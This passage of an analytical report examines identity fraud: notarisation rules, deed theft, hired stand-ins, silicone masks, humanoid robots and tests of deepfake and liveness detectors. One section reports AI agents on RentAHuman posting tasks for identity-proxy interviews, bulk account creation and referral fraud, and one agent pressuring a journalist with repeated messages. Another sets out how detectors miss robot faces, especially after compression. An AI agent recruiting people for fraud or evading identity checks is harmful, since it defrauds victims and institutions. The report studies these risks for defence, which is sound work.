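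The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1777* (2025), the SECURE Notarization Act, would replace much of this variety with a national minimum and let notaries in every state work remotely. Notaries would have to use at least two kinds of identity check that draw on outside data, unless they knew the signer or a witness vouched for the signer. They would also have to record the session and keep the recording for at least five years, or ten if their state set no period.

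The bill would allow a live video link to satisfy any legal requirement to appear in person, provided that the notarisation affects interstate commerce or relates to a public act or record of the notary's state. Every state would have to recognise other states' notarisations on similar terms. A victim could still ask a court to cancel a deed for impersonation or forgery. But a notary's failure to follow the bill's standards would not by itself invalidate the notarisation, so a buyer's certificate could be valid even if the notary had skipped an identity check.

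States could add requirements for their own notaries if these were consistent with the federal ones. A state would have much less power to require sellers to meet a notary in person, because it would have to accept video notarisations from elsewhere. Alabama's ban on remotely notarised deeds would probably lose much of its force.

The bill was still in committee in both chambers in July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026). If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

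### States that have tightened their rules

Virginia's 2026 law responds to the study by Jones and colleagues, and much of it concerns paper notarisation. Since 1 July 2026, notaries have had to log every paper notarisation, including the type of identity document they saw, and keep the record for five years, according to the National Notary Association's *Big changes coming for Virginia Notaries* (2026). Electronic notaries already had to keep such a log. Anyone buying a notary's seal must now show proof of a commission.

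The training rule takes effect later, on 1 July 2027. New notaries will then have to take a four-hour course, including an hour on property fraud and the financial exploitation of elderly people, and pass an exam. Notaries renewing their commissions will need two hours of training. Until then, a person can become a Virginia notary or electronic notary without any training. An hour on fraud should help a notary recognise a rushed seller who will communicate only by text, but it probably won't teach her to spot a good deepfake.

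Virginia's law also requires clerks who accept electronic filings to offer free alerts that tell owners when someone files a document about their property. Owners have to sign up first, and the alert arrives after the filing, but it could reach them before a thief finds a buyer.

The Alabama Legislature went further in restricting remote sales. Its *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* (2026), in force since October, prohibits remote notarisation of deeds for certain transactions and makes the fraudulent sale of residential property a felony. Notaries may also refuse to act if they suspect deception or coercion, according to the National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* (2026). A version of the bill near passage also required estate agents to obtain identification and ownership records from unfamiliar sellers who weren't physically present, according to The Alabama Baptist's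 *Nearing final passage on title fraud prevention bill*.

Arizona's 2026 law requires signers' right thumbprints in notaries' journals. An earlier Senate version exempted remote sessions if the notary kept, for seven years, a recording that showed the signer's identification. This treated the recording as a substitute for a thumbprint, which works if the recording shows the signer's real face. But a thief who signs in person leaves his own thumbprint even if he uses a false name and a forged licence.

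### Europe's test of equivalence

The European Union has judged remote identity checks by whether they are as reliable as checks made in person. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, covers the certificates behind qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones. A provider issuing a certificate could check the applicant in person, or rely on certain electronic credentials that traced back to an in-person check. It could also use another method that its country recognised, if an accredited assessor confirmed that the method was as reliable as physical presence.

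A 2024 amendment requires these other methods to identify the person with a high level of confidence, which an assessor must still confirm. Physical presence remains an option, but it is no longer the explicit standard for judging the other methods. Applicants can also use the EU's new digital identity wallet or a national electronic ID that meets the highest assurance level.

American state laws tend to list acceptable methods of checking identity. Virginia's list still includes the identity quiz, although criminals can buy many of the answers. Under the European approach, an assessor can reject a method that no longer works without waiting for a legislature to act, but this depends on assessors keeping up with deepfakes between reviews.

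In the EU, eIDAS governs electronic signatures and the identity checks behind them, while each country decides whether a land sale needs a notary and whether the parties must attend. For setting up companies, a 2019 directive requires member states to offer a fully online procedure for at least some types of company. Officials may require a visit only case by case, when they have reason to suspect a false identity. Physical presence is therefore a legal fallback, but a deepfake good enough to avoid suspicion would not trigger it.

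### Thieves can pick the notary

Because states accept each other's notarisations, a thief can choose whichever notary is easiest to fool. In an invented example, a thief trying to sell a plot in Virginia would get past a Virginia notary 10% of the time in person and 5% of the time remotely, and a remote notary under another state's weaker rules 8% of the time. If better training cut both Virginia figures to 2%, his best chance would fall only to 8%, because he could use the other state's notary. The same thing happens whenever one state improves and the others don't. European countries have a similar problem, since they must recognise qualified signatures from one another's providers.

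Thieves can also avoid notaries by forging a seal. They once had to visit the county office to find a deed to copy, but many counties now post images of deeds online, with real notaries' signatures and stamps. Jones and colleagues found that fake rubber stamps were easy to buy. Virginia's rule on buying seals should make buying one harder, but thieves could still copy a stamp themselves or order one from a seller who ignores the rule.

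A ban on remote notarisation of deeds would therefore stop a thief who needs a video call, but not one who uses a counterfeit of an out-of-state notary's stamp. Strict rules for video could also send thieves back to paper. Pat Kinsel, chief executive of Proof, told HousingWire that fraud was already returning to paper channels. His company sells remote notarisation and he gave no figures, but such a shift is what one would expect if remote checks were improving faster than paper ones.

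Checks work better at a step every deed must go through, whichever notary signed it. The settlement agent, who handles the closing, can write to the owner at the address in the tax records. The land office can look up the notary's commission. Some states, including Arizona and Indiana, let owners freeze their title, much as savers in Singapore can lock their money. A freeze is little trouble for an owner who doesn't plan to sell, but a thief would have to undo it before using any notary's certificate to transfer the title.

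### The case for remote notarisation

Supporters of remote notarisation can point out that the paper system it replaces was never very secure. A Virginia notary meeting an unfamiliar signer in person can rely on one identity document, which she examines by eye. In a remote session she needs two forms of proof, such as document analysis and a quiz, unless she knows the signer or has a suitable witness. The in-person notary usually lacks the kind of equipment used at a Mexican bank counter, and is in much the same position as the Sydney passport officers.

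Some notaries notarise documents without the signer present. Jones and colleagues report that about two-thirds of notary misconduct cases in Colorado involved this practice. The request may come from a colleague asking for a favour, a boss pressuring an employee, or a relative who says his mother is too ill to come. Thieves use the same stories, and some pay the notary. A video service makes this misconduct difficult because the recording would show that the signer was absent.

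Remote seals are also harder to forge. A thief would have to get into the notary's account with the company that issues her certificate, whereas with paper he needs only a picture of her stamp. Maughan described a case in which somebody recorded a false deed to a vacant property, bearing a local notary's seal. The title company's staff happened to know the notary, so they phoned her and learned that the signature wasn't hers, which would have been harder to check with a notary three states away.

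*5 common fraud schemes and how title agents can avoid them*, from the title insurer First American, advises agents to insist on in-person notarisation or use a vetted remote service with strong identity checks. Insurers pay when a fraud succeeds, so they have a good reason to give sound advice, though they also earn money from faster closings. ALTA and AARP's *What is Deed Fraud?* recommends that states let notaries use modern identity proofing for in-person signings too, and charge enough to cover the cost.

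Requiring identity proofing at in-person signings would combine the advantages of paper and remote notarisation. The signer would sit in front of the notary, where he can't inject a video, and would also have to pass the document analysis and quiz. He could sign electronically, which would give the deed a seal that a thief can't copy with a rubber stamp. Rhode Island took a step in this direction in June 2026, when it allowed notaries to turn away signers who refuse identity proofing or won't pay for it. Adding a recording would remove most of the remaining disadvantages of paper notarisation.

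The recording is less useful when a thief uses a deepfake. Police can identify a thief who shows his own face, and the risk of being identified may deter him. With a deepfake, the recording shows a synthetic or stolen face, so police have to rely on traces such as the thief's device, his location and the bank account that received the money.

The National Notary Association, which represents notaries who work in person and remotely, called meeting the signer physically the fail-safe solution to deepfakes. That is an overstatement, because notaries have often accepted forged ID cards in person, but the claim holds for injected video. The Association also notes that remote notarisation is optional everywhere, so a notary can refuse to offer it for a deed or power of attorney without waiting for a change in the law.

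### Nobody has compared the fraud rates

No figures cited here show whether remotely notarised deeds are more often fraudulent than paper ones. Title insurers report the fraud they see, however the parties signed. In 2023, 28% of insurers saw at least one attempt at seller impersonation, and in April 2024 alone 19% did. Fraud and forgery rose from an average of 19% of title claims between 2013 and 2020 to 44% in 2022. Remote notarisation spread in the same years, but so did online land records, cheap forgeries and stolen data.

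In the FBI's figures, complaints about property fraud of all kinds fell from 11,727 in 2022 to 9,521 in 2023, and reported losses fell from $397 million to $145 million. Maughan told Inman that only a very small percentage of last year's roughly four million home sales involved deed fraud.

Here too, vendors supply most of the figures on deepfakes. Entrust, which sells identity verification, estimates that deepfakes account for 40% of attempts to defeat video biometric checks. The estimate isn't limited to notarisation and doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. NotaryLive's figures on customer satisfaction and on savings of up to $444 per loan come from studies of mortgage closings. They are evidence that remote closings are convenient, but they don't show whether remote closings are safe.

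A fair comparison of remote and in-person notarisation would need the number of deeds notarised each way and the number that later proved fraudulent. It would also have to compare similar sales. Owners of vacant land often live far away and may prefer a video call, so remote notarisation could have a higher fraud rate only because it handles riskier property. Deeds with counterfeit stamps would need their own category, since no notary saw the thief. Virginia's electronic certificates must state whether the signer appeared in person or remotely, so the state could begin collecting some of this data from its own records.

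### When a seller should have to come in

The defender's sum used earlier roughly shows when a personal appearance is worth requiring. Suppose that meeting a notary costs a seller $30 more in time and travel than a video call, that a plot is worth $100,000, and that one vacant-land sale in 200 is an attempted fraud. The average loss at stake is $500 per sale, so the visit pays for itself if it raises the share of frauds stopped by at least six percentage points. If only one sale in 10,000 is fraudulent, the average is $10, and the visit can't pay for itself even if it stops every fraud that video would miss. All these figures except the value of the plot are invented.

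Requiring a visit for all sales would therefore be hard to justify, but requiring one for sales of empty, unmortgaged land by an unfamiliar seller would be a fairly small burden. In *Preventing Seller Impersonation Fraud in Residential and Commercial Transactions*, the North Carolina Real Estate Commission already tells estate agents to assume that a seller they haven't met is a scammer until proven otherwise.

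The burden is also much smaller than with Social Security offices. People rarely sell land, and most towns have notaries, some of whom travel to their customers. A seller who lives in another state can visit a notary near home, and the state where the land lies will normally accept the result, although HousingWire describes in-person verification as impossible for such sellers. The buyer's side then receives a stamp from a notary it has never heard of. The settlement agent can deal with this by choosing the notary and exchanging the documents with her directly, so the seller never handles the seal.

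As in the earlier house sale example, requiring a visit alone won't necessarily deter a thief. With the same invented figures, he would still expect to make $19,500 from a $100,000 plot. The notary therefore needs to check more than the card he hands her, and somebody should write to the owner at an address the thief didn't supply.

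## Hired stand-ins, masks and humanoid robots

A thief who needs someone to appear before a notary or bank clerk can send a stand-in. He can hire a person, disguise a helper with a silicone mask or, in principle, use a humanoid robot presented as a person. Hiring people is cheapest, and gangs do it routinely. Criminals have worn realistic masks in many cases. There seems to be no recorded case of a robot passing an identity check at a counter.

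### Mules and impersonators

A stand-in is a real person who appears in place of someone else or on their behalf. Some stand-ins tell the clerk the truth about who they are. A money mule who opens an account in his own name lies about who will use it, but his face matches his passport and his fingerprints match government records, so a stricter identity check only confirms his identity. A Bronx crew allegedly walked homeless people into bank branches as stand-ins of this kind.

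An impersonator gives another person's name, so either his document is false or it is genuine and his face doesn't truly match it. Comparing his face or fingerprints with the issuer's records should expose him. For a mule, the bank has to rely on questions about what the account is for, limits on what a new account can receive, and monitoring after it opens.

Mules are cheap to hire. In February 2026 somebody advertised $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Other adverts offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for registering at an exchange and passing its identity check. These are advertised prices, and nobody knows whether anyone was paid. The $150 is still less than the $269 per account that a bribed TD Bank clerk in Florida collected, although the clerk's customers didn't have to find a person willing to show their face.

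### A marketplace where software hires people

The adverts appeared on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can hire people for jobs in the physical world. Software engineer Alex Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. As Becher (2026) explains in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, a developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate or posts a task for them to apply for. The site holds the payment until the worker uploads proof, such as a photo tagged with the time and place, and the agent releases the money.

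Such a site could weaken the main argument for visits, which is that software can't turn up at a branch. An agent could, in theory, advertise for visitors in 50 cities at once, saving the organiser the recruiting work that used to require contacts or a lot of messages. But each visit would still take up a person's afternoon and put that person in front of a clerk and a camera, so visits would become cheaper but still cost far more than further automated attempts.

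Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, made the first systematic study of the site. On 20 February they collected all 303 postings in its public feed. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had arrived through programmatic channels, which let software post a task without anyone filling in a web form. People can also use these channels, so the figure doesn't show how many postings AI agents wrote. But some accounts posted too quickly for someone typing by hand, including one that made 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds. The true share of automated postings could be higher than 32.7%, because software can operate an ordinary browser. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a posting was automated, since the site's data described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases.

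The two researchers sorted the postings separately, agreed on most of them and settled the rest by discussion. They found six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Postings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library and reporting its opening hours |
| Account and credential fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
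| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering at a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Help with one-time codes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with a login code |

Some of these postings are abusive only under a broad definition. For example, the reconnaissance group includes a $10 request for a photograph of a glacier. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, with 35 abusive postings across the six groups but 51 in a later test of screening rules.

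### What the identity-proxy postings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar describe one of the four identity-proxy postings in detail. The poster wanted a native English speaker to adopt a ready-made professional profile, use it at every stage of interviews for a software job, and then speak under it in daily team meetings. The worker had to promise "discretion and confidentiality at all times". The poster offered $1,800 for about 30 hours of work. Another of the four postings, from the same source, drew 72 applications.

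As described in the paper, none of the four involved a bank, a notary or a government office. They match the fraud in which North Korean workers get remote jobs under false names. A hired person on a video call has a real face and can answer unexpected questions, so deepfake detection software has nothing to find. Checking that the person from the interview also turns up for work wouldn't help much either, because here the stand-in was supposed to attend the meetings too.

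Four postings are too few to show how common such requests are. The sample covers two weeks, and 57% of the postings date from the first few days, when many people were probably trying out a new site. The researchers couldn't see private messages, where posters might ask for something different from what they advertised.

The site could have screened out much of what they found. Seven simple rules, such as searching for requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another messaging app, flagged 52 postings, only one of them wrongly. A careful criminal could reword an advert to get past these rules.

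### How many jobs anyone completed

Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed no hires. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters get the work done free by asking applicants to send proof of it when they apply. One of the two tested this by following an Instagram page as instructed and sending a screenshot, but never heard back. Posters may also have closed tasks they no longer needed, and one test can't show which explanation is more common.

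Journalists' experiences were similar. Reece Rogers of Wired offered himself for hire at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Every task turned out to be advertising for an AI start-up. In March a man returned a lobster to the sea for an agent and filmed its release, but he complained that he hadn't been paid the $270. The people running the agent said they had sent it. Futurism, which reported the dispute, noted that the job hadn't been strictly automated.

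Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, when RentAHuman had more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 open tasks. The number of separate tasks was probably much smaller, because one posting can offer hundreds of places. In February the site's 303 postings offered 12,049 places in all, the same as the number of "bounties" on its home page. Growth has since slowed. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and the site listed just over 787,000 profiles in early December.

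RentAHuman is weak evidence of a new supply of impostors for bank counters. Its postings show that people will advertise for identity fraud on a public website and that others will apply. Gangs already recruit successfully through social media and in person, so the site matters mainly if it makes recruiting much faster.

Hired helpers may also not know what they are helping with. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a person hired for one small step may have no criminal intent, and that their liability probably depends on what they knew. An unwitting courier who collects an envelope won't look nervous and can't tell the police much. But this works only for errands, because anyone who hands a clerk a passport in another person's name knows they are lying.

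The personhood credentials discussed earlier rely on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline, but an agent could pay someone to attend an enrolment office for it. If each person can get only one credential, the agent still needs a new recruit for each one, so it can't get thousands of accounts by hiring one person.

### Silicone masks

A helper can wear a mask to look like someone else. Special-effects companies make silicone masks that cover the whole head and neck, with no visible join above the collar. The wearer's eyes show through, and the mask's mouth opens when he speaks.

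*Hyper-realistic face masks* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2017) describes two crimes in which such masks fooled people. A white bank robber in the United States wore a mask of a black man, and six of seven tellers then identified an innocent black man as the robber from photographs. A young Asian man flew from Hong Kong to Canada disguised as an elderly white man. The crew found out only because he took the mask off during the flight and another passenger noticed.

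To see whether such cases were flukes, the researchers put a man on a bench on a university campus in Britain or Japan and asked passers-by what they thought of him. In 160 interviews, he wore a realistic mask. Two people mentioned a mask without prompting, and three more did when the interviewer asked whether anything about him was unusual. When the interviewer asked directly whether he was wearing a mask, 42.5% said yes, compared with 8.6% of people who had seen a man with no mask.

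Those people stood 5 or 20 metres away, much farther than a clerk does. *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) reports a test at two metres. At the Science Museum in London, 54 visitors played passport officers, and a masked man with hand luggage played a traveller returning from Spain. He stayed in view throughout.

| What the visitors did | Share |
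|---|---|
| Accepted the masked man as matching a photo of the mask | 82% |
| Accepted him as matching a photo of a different, real man | 8% |
| Mentioned a mask when asked for any other reason to refuse him entry | 13% |
| Said he had no mask after reading that he might be wearing one | 10% |

The 8% is probably two people, since only about half of the visitors saw that passport, so it offers little reassurance. The researchers also started with a mask from a catalogue and looked for a photo that resembled it. A criminal could have a mask made to resemble the photo in a stolen passport, and more people would presumably accept it.

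The 90% detection rate after a warning may overstate how well people can spot a mask. Every visitor saw the masked man, so the experiment didn't measure how many would have accused an honest traveller after the same warning. In the 2017 study, when people had to pick the one mask out of 20 photographs, British participants wrongly chose 2.5 real faces on average.

Skill at matching faces didn't help visitors notice the mask. Those who noticed it early scored 83% on the standard face-matching test, and the others scored 81%. If a bank gives doubtful cases to its best face-matchers, as White and colleagues suggest, those people won't necessarily be good at spotting masks, which may be a separate skill. Sanders and Jenkins (2018), in *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection*, found that people vary widely in this skill and that the most useful clues are around the eyes. Training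 may help, particularly if it teaches clerks to look there.

Unlike the man at the museum, a mortgage applicant is interviewed, and the conversation gives a clerk more to go on. Masks mute smiles and frowns, and Sanders, Ueda and colleagues expect them to muffle sounds that need the lips, such as b, p and m. They suggested these clues after watching people wear the masks, but did not test the clues.

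### The false French minister

In 2015 and 2016, a gang carried out the best-known mask fraud entirely remotely. Its members posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked politicians and rich businesspeople to pay for secret state operations. According to Monaco Tribune (2020), one member wore a silicone mask of Le Drian on video calls and sat behind a desk with flags and a portrait of the president. The gang approached more than 150 people and deceived three.

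Those three together lost about €55 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil get jail* (2020). The Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, sent €20 million. An appeal court confirmed that Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch were the masterminds and sentenced Chikli to ten years in prison and Lasarevitsch to seven.

About 2% of the gang's attempts succeeded, but it took an average of about €18 million from each victim it fooled. The mask didn't have to be very good, because the victims saw it through a webcam and the gang controlled the lighting, the distance and the length of the call. A deepfake could now replace the silicone mask. A victim could have ended the fraud by insisting on meeting the minister at his ministry, but a trip to the victim's own bank would only have confirmed that the victim wanted to pay.

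### What today's robots can pass for

Robot makers have made more progress with walking than with faces. When the Chinese carmaker Xpeng showed its IRON robot in November 2025, its walk was so natural that viewers suspected a person inside, and staff cut open the covering of its leg on stage to show the machinery. From across a room, IRON could be mistaken for a person in a bodysuit, but it has a curved display in place of a face, so it couldn't pass for a customer at a counter.

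Moya, a humanoid robot from the Shanghai company DroidUp, costs about $173,000 and has a human-looking face and skin that the company says is warm. It might pass for a person in a photograph or short video, or briefly at a distance. Nobody has shown it walking into an office, taking a card from a wallet, signing a form and answering a stranger's questions without anyone noticing that it is a robot. A clerk could notice something wrong at any of those steps.

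Other makers sell realistic robots as companions. The Chinese company UBTech calls its U1 the first full-sized, ultra-realistic humanoid designed for mass production, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). Chang (2026) reports in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* that the robot has silicone skin. In the United States, Realbotix has begun taking orders for lifelike robots at under $12,000, but these are torsos without arms, according to Thompson (2026) in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*. "Ultra-realistic" is a sales claim, and a buyer who wants a companion has no reason to examine the robot the way a suspicious clerk would.

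Humanoid robots are getting cheaper, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), but the article covers humanoid robots in general, most of which are not designed to look like a real person.

Robots would have to become much cheaper before they made sense for ordinary fraud. A gang that sends a robot risks losing it to the police rather than having a member jailed. If the robot convinced clerks as often as a human impostor did, and the gang lost it one time in ten, the gang would need to buy it for less than $55,000 to break even, based on the invented figures used earlier for a visit. For the theft of a $1 million house, even Moya's price would hardly matter. Price therefore protects ordinary customers for now, while owners of valuable property depend on robots still being unconvincing.

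### Deepfake detectors and a robot's face

A robot could be useful to a fraudster on a video call sooner than in person, because the picture can hide its neck, cables and missing arms. In October 2026, Chen and Xu asked in *RoboFake* whether existing software would detect such a robot. They define a "RoboFake" as a physical robot face shown to a camera, or to people, to pass it off as human.

Deepfake detectors look for traces of editing, such as the edge where software has blended a false face into a picture. A recording of a robot has no such traces, because the camera has filmed a real object. Defences against injection attacks don't help either, because the picture comes from the camera. Showing a robot face to the camera is a presentation attack, but with a face that moves and talks by itself.

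Chen and Xu used published recordings of a robot head that moves its lips in time with speech, rather than building their own. The main set has 39 clips of the physical robot and 13 computer-made clips of it speaking the same sentences, and one more ten-second clip was filmed separately. They ran all the clips through six public deepfake detectors and three public liveness models, which are trained to recognise photos, screens and masks in front of a camera.

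They set each program so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the frames in a standard collection of genuine videos, and then left the setting alone. They also cropped, resized and compressed videos of real people in the same way as the robot clips, in case the processing alone made a face look fake.

| Program | Type | Robot frames flagged, main clips | Robot frames flagged, separate clip | Frames of real people flagged |
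|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Deepfake detector | 99.9% | 86.9% | 10.9% |
| SRM | Deepfake detector | 99.5% | 100% | 11.6% |
| F3Net | Deepfake detector | 96.7% | 100% | 14.7% |
| Xception | Deepfake detector | 46.7% | 95.9% | 10.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Deepfake detector | 6.4% | 0% | 11.0% |
| SBI | Deepfake detector | 4.4% | 99.1% | 6.7% |
| MiniFASNet | Liveness model | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
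| AENet | Liveness model | 98.2% | 0% | 4.9% |
| MN3 | Liveness model | 18.3% | 0% | 5.5% |

On the main clips, EfficientNet-B4 and SBI flagged the robot less often than they flagged real people. Yet SBI flagged nearly every frame of a separate ten-second clip of the same robot. One clip can't establish much, but results that vary this widely suggest that a bank couldn't rely on any one of the detectors.

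Ordinary image compression, which video calls also use, made detection worse. When Chen and Xu compressed the frames fairly heavily, Effort's rate on the main clips fell from 99.9% to 33.2%. With light compression, Xception's rate fell from 46.7% to 9.4%.

Chen and Xu then tested what the detectors were reacting to. When they covered the robot's face and left the background visible, the detectors no longer rated the robot as more suspicious than a person. When they showed only the face, three of the six detectors rated the filmed robot as more fake than the computer-made version of it. A program that recognised computer-made images should do the opposite. Chen and Xu conclude that the detectors catch today's robots because the faces don't look human, and that this protection will weaken as the faces become more lifelike.

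The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The researchers had only one physical robot, which had a plainly artificial face and spoke three sentences. They had no realistic face to test, so they offer the decline as a hypothesis. They also tested free, public programs on single frames, while a bank may buy a better program that tracks a face over time.

The liveness models seem the more promising approach, because they test whether a living face is in front of the camera. MiniFASNet flagged every robot frame by a wide margin and runs quickly on an ordinary computer, but it also flagged 14% of the frames of real people. Its input includes the robot's neck and cables, which may partly explain its success, so a robot wearing a collar and a scarf could be harder to detect.

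None of this measures what would happen in a meeting. A clerk would see the robot from several angles, hear its motors, hand it a pen and notice if it had been wheeled in. With today's robots, she would almost certainly do better than the software did. But we can't assume she always will, since most people at the Science Museum saw a mask from two metres away and did not question it.

### Which counter checks would still work

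Controlling the camera has been the most reliable advantage of a visit so far, but it doesn't protect against a false body. A mask or robot made to look like the victim could even pass a face comparison with the issuer's record, the kind of check used in Mexico, because it copies the face in that record.

The table gives a judgment of how each check would fare, based on how it works. Nobody has tried these checks on a realistic robot.

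| Check | Hired lookalike | Mask of the victim | Realistic robot of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk compares the face with a photo | Often passes | Could often pass | Could often pass |
| Software compares the face with the issuer's record | Usually fails | Could pass | Could pass |
| Fingerprint compared with the issuer's record | Fails without a copied print | Fails without a copied print | Fails without a copied print |
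| Test for blood flow in the face | Passes | Should fail | Should fail |
| Customer's own security key and PIN | Fails unless stolen | Fails unless stolen | Fails unless stolen |

Fingerprints and keys are the strongest checks because a more convincing face doesn't help an impostor pass either one. A thief can copy a fingerprint, but a human impostor can wear the copy too, so a robot adds little to that risk. The agent still has to look at the finger, as NIST requires at its highest level. Robertson and colleagues note that an iris scan could also identify someone wearing a mask, since the mask leaves the eyes uncovered.

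Chen and Xu expect tests for life to work better than tests for forgery. Blood changes the colour of human skin slightly with each heartbeat, and a camera can detect this, whereas silicone has no blood. They haven't tested this hypothesis on a robot either. Camera-based pulse readings have also tended to work less well on darker skin, so a bank would need an alternative for honest customers who fail.

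Heat is a weaker clue. Robertson and colleagues suggest using infrared cameras to spot masks, but researchers building test data for liveness checks already warm some mannequin heads to fool such cameras, and DroidUp advertises warm skin.

Tests designed for live deepfakes would probably fail as well. The test with hands and glasses that exposed two false property sellers worked because the software couldn't redraw the picture properly. With a mask or robot, there is no picture to redraw, so if the robot can lift its hand, the hand will cover the face just as a real one would.

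A clerk at a counter can ask a visitor to do things that are harder for a robot than for a person, such as filling in and signing a form, finding a particular page in a passport, or walking with the clerk to another desk. A robot would need fine control of its hands as well as a realistic face. These tasks don't expose a person wearing a mask, who can do all of them.

Some honest customers would also fail checks meant to catch masks and robots. A person with a tremor, a prosthetic arm or poor sight may struggle to fill in a form, and facial paralysis or reconstructive surgery can make a face look as stiff as a mask. Because robot impostors are rare, a clerk told to watch for them would stop far more of these customers than robots. It makes more sense to require a fingerprint or key from everyone for the riskiest transactions and leave clerks to judge the conversation.

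Unattended counters are the most exposed. At a kiosk where software does all the checking, nobody is there to see a helper holding up a false head. An agent watching on a screen sees only what the cameras show, so the cameras need to cover the whole visitor and the doorway.

### Signs that the threat has become practical

The clearest early evidence would come from an experiment like the one at the Science Museum, with a robot in place of the masked man. If ordinary people sat two metres from it for several minutes, talked to it and mostly failed to notice, clerks could no longer count on recognising a robot. Chen and Xu propose a similar test for software, using footage of a real person, a robot copy of that person and a deepfake of them. If the liveness models flagged a realistic robot no more often than the real person, that would confirm Chen and Xu's fear.

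Robots would also need hands that can handle paperwork and legs that can get them through a door and into a chair without help. If two people had to carry a robot in, both would be in view of the cameras, and either could have gone to the counter instead.

The price of humanoid robots matters most once someone sells custom faces. A companion robot with a stock face doesn't look like any particular person, so it is of little use for claiming someone else's account. That would change if a maker copied faces from photographs without checking that the people shown had agreed. Rental would matter too, because a gang could use a $173,000 robot for a day without buying it.

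The first real case of impersonation by robot will probably come from a video call, where a head and shoulders are enough and the equipment already exists. Companies that check identities remotely could look for such cases now by sending people to inspect a sample of unusual sessions and reporting any false heads separately from deepfakes. Police reports of masks or robot heads seized from account-opening gangs would be stronger evidence than a manufacturer's stage demonstration. As long as gangs can hire a willing person for $150, they have little reason to use a robot.
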